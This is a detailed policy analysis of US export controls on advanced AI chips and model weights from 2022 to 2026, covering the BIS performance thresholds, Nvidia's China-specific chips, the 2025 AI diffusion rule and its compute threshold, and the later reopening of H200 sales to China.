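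Another objection was that the ban would help Chinese chip designers. They had few customers because their products were worse than Nvidia's, and without more customers they could not improve them. BIS had already told Nvidia and AMD by letter to stop selling their best chips to China. When the letters became public in September 2022, critics pointed out that Chinese buyers would now have to buy Chinese chips. Allen agreed, and he thought this was why BIS could not stop at chips and why the October rule also restricted chip design software, chipmaking machines and the components of those machines. He described the aim for large parts of the Chinese industry as "strangling with an intent to kill".

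Rasser and Wolf added that money alone would not make China self-sufficient. China had missed the domestic production targets it set in 2015, and it lacked skilled people as well as equipment. They were more concerned that companies in other countries would design their products without American parts to escape the rules, and called this a calculated risk. BIS said it had aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and that China did not make. This approach resembles a foreign availability test, though BIS did not apply the four formal criteria.

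Other critics thought the controls had come too soon. They argued that a later ban would hurt China more, because the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling about every ten months. Rasser and Wolf doubted that anyone could time a ban so well. Researchers might find ways to train good models with less computing power, and Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad. No American or allied rule prevented such rentals unless the provider knew that the work was for weapons of mass destruction.

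One commenter raised the objection most relevant to the risk, citing research showing that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this might be true of certain weapons, but said that advanced chips were "critical" for the most advanced ones, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design them. It gave no example or figure in reply.

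### The October 2022 rule

In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials listed what worried them. They said China was using advanced computing to:

- speed up military decisions, planning and logistics
- improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming
- design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles
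- track and monitor its own citizens

The evidence given for the controls was mostly about Chinese intentions and past conduct. It included China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, an American intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and the 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List for supercomputing and related work.

The technical threshold was much more exact. The new entry, 3A090, covered a chip if it met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. It also had to score at least 4,800 when BIS multiplied its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If it could work at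 several bit lengths, the highest score counted.

Some chips can skip the zeros in a table of numbers, and their makers advertise the higher speed that results. The BIS rule counts only the speed without skipping zeros, which for Nvidia's chips is usually half the advertised figure.

The link test was meant to identify chips made for data centres. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas a games console needs one powerful chip that exchanges data with few others. Chinese customers could therefore still buy fast chips with slow links. By default, BIS would refuse a licence for chips that met both tests. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, which in practice meant nearly all chips made abroad, including those that a Taiwanese factory made for Nvidia.

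BIS controlled the chips for "regional stability", one of the broader reasons for control in its rulebook. For the chipmaking equipment in the same rule, it expressly declined to use the section 4817 procedure, which includes a public comment period, saying the need was too urgent.

### The A800 and H800

The rule restricted only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could export a chip legally by keeping it below one of them. Its A100, the leading data-centre chip until late 2022, had a computing score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same computing speed and a link speed of 400. It then cut the link speed of the newer H100 from 900 to 400 to make the H800.

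The H800 could legally be sold to China because its link was slower, even though its score of 15,832 was the same as the H100's and more than three times the limit. With a slower link, chips spend more time waiting for each other, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. Within the year, BIS concluded that certain chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

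Nvidia had not broken any rule. Officials wanted to hinder the training of large models and had chosen two measurements as proxies for a chip's ability to train them. Nvidia changed the one that mattered less to its customers. A less precise rule would have been harder to design around, but companies would also have had more trouble complying with it.

### Performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and put the size of the chip in its place. It renamed the score total processing performance (TPP) and divided it by the area of the chip's silicon die in square millimetres to get a second figure, performance density:

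TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area

Density matters because a limit on TPP alone would let a company split one large chip into two smaller ones, each below the limit, and sell the pair. Halving a chip halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays the same and a density limit still covers the smaller chip. The new limits on sales of data-centre chips to China were as follows.

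| TPP | Performance density | What the seller had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Get a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days for possible refusal |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days for possible refusal |

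Rhodium Group's *All In*, an October 2023 analysis by a research firm that follows China's economy, calculates how this affected existing products. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 6.04, just above the limit of 5.92. The A800 and H800 were now banned, like the chips they were adapted from. Rhodium Group interpreted the rule as a message to chip companies that designing products for China was pointless, because BIS would eventually restrict those too.

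The density test also has a gap, because it doesn't cover chips with a TPP under 1,600, however dense they are. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496 and still need a licence, but a quarter of one would have a TPP of 1,248 and wouldn't. The buyer would have to connect four times as many chips, which would cost more and reduce performance.

On the day BIS announced the rule, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, pointed out a second gap in CNAS (2023). The density calculation uses the area of all the logic on a chip, including parts that do nothing for AI. A designer could therefore lower the density by adding useless silicon. This has practical limits, because a chip with a TPP above 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the size of the H100's die, to bring its density below 1.6 and avoid the notification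 requirement.

The same rule responded to two reported ways round the ban. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. It also required licences for exports to more countries from which chips might travel on to China, though it would usually grant these. BIS said it shared the concern about renting chips through the cloud and asked for suggestions.

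### How close the H20 came

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had the same die size as the H100, 814 square millimetres. Nvidia's specifications list the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, excluding the gain from skipping zeros. The figure for the H20 is 296 trillion.

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368, and 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H100 exceeds both upper limits by more than a factor of three. The H20's density of 2.9 is about 9 percent below 3.2, the level at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. Its TPP is only 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below 2,400, and would have reached that limit at 300 trillion operations per second instead of 296. A chip with a die of that size reaches the TPP limit before the density limit, so Nvidia had used almost all the speed the rule allowed.

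The rule worked by BIS's chosen measure, because the H20 had 15 percent of the H100's computing speed. But a chip also needs memory, which neither TPP nor density measures. Nvidia gave the H20 memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. Nvidia could also restore the fast links, because BIS no longer tested for them.

This matters because training a model and running it put different demands on a chip. Training is mostly arithmetic. When a finished model writes an answer, it produces one word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch a large share of the model's weights from memory, so the processor is often idle. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (December 2024) reports that Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI argued that the H20 was poor value for training leading models but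 not for running them, and recommended banning it.

Nvidia once told investors that it expected to sell over a million H20s in China in 2024, for about $12 billion. The chip stayed legal to sell there through the end of the Biden administration. The Trump administration later blocked its sale, then allowed it again.

Many of the harms BIS named come from running models. An army that uses AI to recognise targets or plan its logistics trains the system once and then runs it every day. BIS justified the new limits in its 2023 rule by pointing to training, and the H20 met those limits but was still well suited to running models.

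### High-bandwidth memory

In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory chips placed close to the processor to shorten the distance data travels. Every leading AI chip uses it, and by one estimate it accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. Before the December controls, they could sell most HBM to China. Huawei got the memory for its Ascend AI chips from these same suppliers, mainly Samsung.

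The new measure works like performance density, dividing the speed at which a stack delivers data by the stack's area. According to CSIS, a ban on sales to all of China applies above 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so a stack of 100 square millimetres would reach the limit at 330 gigabytes per second. The limit rules out all memory newer than a generation first sold in 2016, and even that generation can be sold only directly to a user who will not put it in AI chips.

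BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives the reasons for restricting memory. Advanced AI models and supercomputers could help with military and intelligence work, support powerful cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance. They could also make it easier for "non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction. This last reason is an odd fit for a restriction on China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and has many experts of its own. A non-expert using a chatbot is a different actor who would cause harm by a different route, and BIS did not explain how keeping memory stacks from Chinese chip companies would hinder that person.

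The rule also excluded memory already permanently attached to a processor. A processor with attached memory had to meet only the 2023 limits on TPP and density, which BIS did not change. Samsung could therefore no longer sell Huawei a stack of HBM3, a recent generation, but Nvidia could sell a Chinese company an H20 with HBM3 attached. This exclusion makes sense as a way to hold back Chinese chipmakers, one of BIS's stated aims, but less sense as a way to keep fast memory from the Chinese army.

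Chinese companies had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that Washington was likely to impose restrictions, and by early August the companies were building up huge stocks. CSIS considers this opportunity to stockpile one of the greatest weaknesses of the approach, because the United States updated its rules about once a year and Chinese buyers reacted within weeks.

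### Results by the end of 2024

CSIS found many failures in how Washington had carried out the controls, but thought the controls had clearly had an effect. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had expected to produce hundreds of thousands of wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month with its 7-nanometre process, but was stuck in the low tens of thousands. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had some interest in saying so, but companies do not usually publicise a shortage of what they most need.

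Buyers again used intermediaries to get around the controls, this time on a larger scale. Reporters for The Information found at least eight smuggling networks, each involved in deals worth more than $100 million. Huawei used shell companies to get AI chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, until Washington ordered TSMC to stop in November 2024. CSIS noted that Nvidia's quarterly revenue from Singapore had grown from under $1 billion to nearly $8 billion in two years, which could be a sign of smuggling. But CSIS thought no reported smuggling came close to the scale a leading AI developer would soon need. If that is right, banning the whole country worked better than listing four supercomputer buyers because, as Allen's argument requires, moving chips in bulk is harder than moving enough for a few machines.

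These results cover wafers, chips and AI companies, so they do not show how much the controls reduced the harms that BIS had listed, such as those from missiles, nuclear weapons and surveillance.

### The number and the harms

By October 2023 the list of harms had grown to include drones, automatic target recognition, "missile fusion", guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks. Rhodium Group summarised the "theory of harm" in three steps: chips above the threshold go into data centres, the data centres train leading AI models, and those models may have military uses. The first two steps are well supported. For the third, BIS cited an intelligence assessment of China's ambitions and its general progress in AI. In its stated reasons, BIS did not connect a TPP of 4,800 with any particular military task, or estimate what a Chinese weapons designer could do with chips rated at 5,000 but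 not with chips rated at 4,000.

BIS seems to have based its limits on a product, the A100. That chip had a score of 4,992, a link speed of 600 and a density of 6.04, and BIS set the limits at 4,800, 600 and 5.92. This is a sensible way to catch the best chip on the market and everything after it. Officials chose the computer threshold in 2000 in much the same way, but they set it just above a product instead of just below one.

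TPP may be the wrong measure for some of the harms. Simulations of nuclear explosions traditionally use 64-bit numbers, because rounding errors build up over a long calculation, while AI models can use 8 or 16 bits. Since BIS counts a chip's highest score, an AI chip's TPP normally reflects its low-precision speed. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, which would give it a score of 4,288, below the main limit. BIS did have a separate control on parts for Chinese supercomputers, and it defined a supercomputer mainly by 64-bit speed: 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet.

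A commenter asked BIS to identify what really concerned it about supercomputers, because the rule seemed to cover even an ordinary laptop if someone used it in one. BIS replied that it had already done so, repeated its definition of a supercomputer, and added that the introduction to the 2022 rule had explained the national security concerns. But readers can't tell from a definition of a supercomputer which of the items used in or around it are dangerous.

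BIS has two fair defences here. The first is secrecy. Rasser and Wolf say that most of the military details are classified, and BIS told another commenter that it shares the background to its controls with its industry advisers, particularly in closed sessions. The second is that AI is a general capability, so nobody in 2022 could have listed everything an army might do with a good model, and a government that waited for proof of each use would act too late. But this second defence supports only the modest claim that more computing power probably helps a rival's armed forces in many ways, not a list that names hypersonic missiles and nuclear tests as if officials had traced the chips to each.

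The missing connection caused trouble with allies. Rasser and Wolf wrote that the Dutch government was willing to block sales to military users but seemed to find the danger from chipmaking machines too indirect, since the machines only make chips for computers that then help to design weapons. They urged Washington to explain its reasoning better and share more intelligence. The Netherlands did restrict the machines in 2023, but set a different threshold. Both governments based their thresholds on how precisely a machine can position a silicon wafer, because Chinese factories need that precision to make advanced chips with older equipment. The Dutch required licences for machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better. In October 2023 BIS extended its own rule to 2.4 nanometres, which covered a Dutch machine two generations older.

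## The January 2025 rule on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It extended US export controls, which already covered AI chips, to model weights for the first time. The control on weights never took practical effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But to write the control, BIS had to decide which models were dangerous enough to restrict, and what a restriction could achieve when other developers were giving similar models away.

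### What entry 4E091 covered

BIS added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (100 trillion trillion additions and multiplications). A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. BIS would normally refuse licences for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners. The partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The licensing terms are in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

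The entry also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips. If a French company trained a large enough model on such chips in Paris, it needed a US licence to send the weights to Brazil.

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out two exemptions. The control did not apply to open-weight models, whatever their size. It also did not apply to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

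The rule itself defined the second exemption by the number of operations used in training. BIS would work out how many operations it would take to train a model that matched the most advanced published model on common benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that were exempt. If the number were 3 × 10^26, for example, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a licence. Companies might struggle to work out the number themselves, so they could ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt.

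Under the diffusion rule, each better open-weight model would release additional closed models from control. None of the 1990s controls had a provision like this. The Stanford researchers had wanted officials to drop the computer control once uncontrollable machines could do every important job, but that depended on someone carrying out a new study. The rule compared closed models with open-weight models, including American ones, so it was closer to a test of marginal risk than of foreign availability.

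The first exemption let a company with the most powerful model in the world publish its weights for anyone to download, including the Chinese army. Yet the same company needed a licence to send the weights privately to a bank in Warsaw, and BIS would probably refuse. BIS had little choice about the exemption, because its rules exclude published software. Companies that spend heavily on a model have commercial reasons not to give it away, and the control depended on those reasons continuing to hold.

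### Countries and storage

The rule sorted the world into three groups and treated chips and weights differently in each.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners | No licence for companies based in the group | No licence for companies based in the group, if they stored the weights securely |
| Most other countries | Licences normally granted up to a national cap | Licences normally refused to local companies |
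| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused to local companies |

The rule capped most countries in the middle group at a total of 790 million TPP each from 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap was about 50,000 H100s. A government could get up to twice as much by giving Washington assurances. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the cap.

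American and partner companies could also keep controlled weights in the middle group of countries without a licence, but only in buildings that met BIS's security conditions. These included:

- computers used for no other organisation's data
- server rooms without windows, and either a constant guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response
- staff checks to keep out people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country
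- a limit on how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights

The last condition was meant to stop a thief from copying the file slowly. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a well-defined interface, such as one that only answers users' questions. Copying a one-terabyte file in six months takes a speed of about 63 kilobytes per second.

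BIS also told operators to plan their security around an adversary's capabilities, intentions and opportunities, the site's weak points, and the probability and consequences of an attack. That covers most of a threat model, which is more than BIS offered in its own announcement.

The conditions had gaps. A company that kept its weights in the United States was not exporting them, so the licence requirement did not oblige it to protect them in this way, although a thief could steal them there too. The rule also waived the deemed export requirement for permanent employees of American and partner companies, so a foreign researcher with a permanent job at an American laboratory could work with the weights without a licence.

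### The harms and the route

BIS said that AI was giving "everyday people increased access to tools that previously required specialized skills". It said malicious actors might use better models to develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out powerful cyber attacks, or abuse human rights, for instance through mass surveillance. Matthew Borman, a senior export control official, added military uses such as weapons systems.

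As in the memory controls a month earlier, BIS put amateurs and governments on the same list. Both might be able to use a leading model through hosted access, which the rule did not restrict. BIS told data centre operators that it would prohibit such access only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The case for controlling weights therefore had to depend on what people could do with the weights that they could not do through hosted access.

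Another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on telecommunications and internet policy, had already worked on this question. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards with some further training and share the altered version. The developer cannot see how they use the model or cut off their access. The French company Mistral, for example, released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

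NTIA was writing about models that developers publish on purpose, but much of this is also true of a stolen closed model. BIS could have described a route in which a foreign government or criminal group steals the weights from a poorly guarded data centre abroad, removes the safeguards, and runs the model where nobody can monitor it. BIS's storage conditions fit this route well. In its announcement, however, BIS did not estimate how likely such a theft was, or how much more damage the thief could do than someone who downloaded the best open-weight model.

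### Monitoring instead of restriction

President Biden had asked in an October 2023 executive order whether the government should do anything about open-weight models. NTIA collected 332 public comments and published its answer in July 2024, six months before the diffusion rule.

NTIA organised the report around marginal risk, the risk that open-weight models add beyond that of closed models and other technologies. It assessed marginal benefits the same way. Open weights let researchers without much money study and adapt leading models, and they let a hospital use a model without sending patient data to another company.

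NTIA concluded that the evidence did not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew, including by restricting access to weights. Officials would test models, decide in advance which signs of danger to look for, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the abilities of closed ones.

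The weakness of this plan is that a restriction could come too late for an open-weight model. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model.

BIS took the opposite approach to closed models, setting up a control before it had evidence about any particular model. By public estimates, no model released by January 2025 had reached the threshold of 10^26 training operations. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because a closed model's developer can still keep the weights from spreading, and a licence requirement imposes little burden while it applies to no existing model. But NTIA had wanted officials to choose indicators of danger and test models against them, whereas BIS relied on the amount of computation used in training.

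### Where 10^26 came from

The 2023 executive order identified worrying models in two ways. It defined them by what they could do, which included, among other things, making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. It also provisionally required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS used the same threshold for 4E091.

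BIS gave no reason for this number in its announcement, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct. More capable models could help people do more harm, and models had generally become more capable as developers used more computing power to train them. Developers also know before training begins roughly how much computing power they will use. They can find out what a model is able to do only by testing it afterwards, and experts may disagree about the results. The number therefore made the item easy to identify, but it was not an explanation of why models above it were dangerous and models below it were not.

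Engineers can estimate the number of operations used to train a language model with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next one. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

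Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the strongest open-weight models when the rule came out, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is 38 percent of the threshold. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would be over it:

6 × 1 trillion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10^26

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a real model well above the line. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate that training it took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest estimate for any model in Epoch's database.

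An outsider who does not know a model's size can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of that speed the developer achieves. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about a month. The 50,000 that BIS would allow a country in the middle group would need about two months, so the cap on chips did not by itself keep such a country from training a model above the threshold.

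### How well compute predicts capability

Evidence against the number already existed when BIS adopted it. In December 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a twelfth of the figure for Llama 3.1. It still beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

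The strongest evidence came two years later, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent progress, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used.

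The disclosure covers most, but not all, of the models. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the figure could be higher for Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The 2025 rule might therefore have covered these two models, which BIS restricted by letter in June 2026. But it would have missed several others that were among the best in the world when they came out.

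Estimates of how fast algorithms improve suggest that any fixed compute threshold will go out of date quickly. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho published with other colleagues in December 2025, estimated that it falls about sixfold a year. At those rates, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later on the slower estimate and about 2.8 × 10^24 on the faster one.

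The rule would not have adjusted for this. More of the capable models would have fallen below 10^26 as algorithms improved, and the second exemption would have released more of those above it as open-weight models improved. BIS could have lowered the threshold, which it described as initial, but nothing in the exemptions would have made the control stricter over time.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had since June 2026 recommended a lower threshold, 10^25, for regulating large AI developers. He expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although McCandlish was not discussing export controls. A threshold of 10^25 would also have covered Llama 3.1 if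 Meta had kept its weights closed, but on the faster estimate of progress it would soon be too high as well.

Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a developer with better algorithms can usually do more with more chips. He also discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But this measure leaves out what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when developers teach it to solve science problems and write code. Computing power and pretraining loss are also both hard for outsiders to check. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

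### Objections and repeal

Most public protest was about chips. The partner list left out 17 members of the European Union, including NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal, and the European Commission said the whole EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. Nvidia complained that the rule covered technology already common in gaming computers and would weaken American companies without reducing any threat. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not rely on American ones.

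The Biden administration replied that the rule's exceptions would allow harmless sales. Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training leading models in the United States and closely allied countries, and would counter attempts to evade the earlier controls. Smith's warning was also less urgent than it sounded, because Chinese factories could not yet make enough advanced chips for China's own companies, though it was more serious for the following decade, when China might have chips to spare.

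The control on weights attracted less attention. Companies could still sell hosted access abroad, and by public estimates the threshold was above every model then on the market.

BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet the storage conditions. In May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department called the rule's requirements "burdensome", according to the research company Kharon. It told its enforcement officials not to apply them and promised a replacement rule.

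The new administration described the danger in much the same terms as the old one. In January Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, said the rule would help ensure that advanced AI "stays out of the hands of our foreign adversaries". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, on the importance of "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries". Because the old administration used this description of the risk to justify the rule and the new one used it while abandoning the rule, the description does little to settle whether the rule was a good idea.

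The department could stop enforcing the rule immediately, but it could not repeal it just by issuing a press release. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department should have submitted the announcement to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final. But as the law firm Pillsbury explains, GAO found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule covered by the Act, and the department had not submitted it.

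BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations, with an instruction not to enforce it, when BIS restricted Anthropic's two models by letter in June 2026.

BIS deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS removed most of the diffusion rule but kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. None of the main changes the law firm lists replaces 4E091 with another control on model weights.

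## Chip sales to China reopen, and critics say the harm was never defined

In 2025 the Trump administration reconsidered the export controls on chips as well as those on model weights. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China. In the summer it allowed the sales again in return for a share of the revenue, and in December it agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed. Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that the chip controls were easy to trade away because no administration had defined the harm they were supposed to prevent.

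### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which amounted to a ban. Tam and Tam reported in *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China* (2025) that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was in Beijing soon afterwards. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. This reason was more specific than most that BIS had given since 2022.

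The ban lasted about three months. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that Washington might loosen its chip controls in a trade deal if China gave it more access to rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. In July, NVIDIA announced it would resume H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was only the company's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. By August the government wanted 15 percent of the revenue, and Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that sell sensitive technology. These may be good reasons to sell chips, but they do not reduce the risk of a Chinese supercomputer.

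On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, for a fee of 25 percent, according to JD Supra. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes his reasons, none of which concerns what China might do with the chips: the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers".

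### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips as fast as these. It now considers each application individually if the chip was already on sale in the United States and meets two technical tests:

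- a TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second

BIS seems to have chosen the numbers to fit particular products again. AMD rates the MI325X at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,920, less than half a percent under the limit. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so its TPP is 15,832. BIS now also limits a processor's memory speed, but that limit is well above the H20's 4,000 gigabytes per second.

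Several of the other conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American buyers. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale there. If Americans had bought two million H200s, Chinese companies could buy up to one million.

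The remaining conditions are about security. The exporter must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical weapons or biological weapons work, and that nobody doing such work will have remote access to them
- describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its own customers
- list any customers from China, Russia and six other places who will rent the chips remotely
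- verify that a buyer offering cloud services will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees
- have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment

The laboratory checks that the chips are no faster than the exporter claimed, so its certificate does not cover how the buyer uses them.

The new policy applies only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips to America before sending them to China, and they incur a 25 percent tariff on the way in. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. Taxing the chips as imports avoids the US Constitution's ban on export taxes.

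BIS said it made the change because the United States needs to maintain its technological superiority and because the new policy was necessary to ensure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). BIS mentioned weapons only in the list of forbidden uses. It did not say whether the dangers it had described in 2022 and 2023 had shrunk or whether it now thought them worth accepting.

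The forbidden uses also bring back the distinction between military and civilian buyers, which the government gave up in 2022. Gregory Allen argued for a countrywide ban on the grounds that American sellers cannot tell the two apart in China, but the January rule relies on sellers and buyers to do so. BIS asks for much more paperwork than it did when shell companies were buying Intel processors, and says it will routinely check the certifications. But the chips will be in Chinese data centres, which American officials cannot inspect without Beijing's cooperation.

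### Few chips arrive

Beijing was a bigger obstacle to sales than Washington. It restricted purchases of the H200 to support Chinese chipmakers, and in early March Nvidia stopped making chips for China, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Huang said many customers had placed orders and production was restarting (Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026)). In July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, China approved its first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

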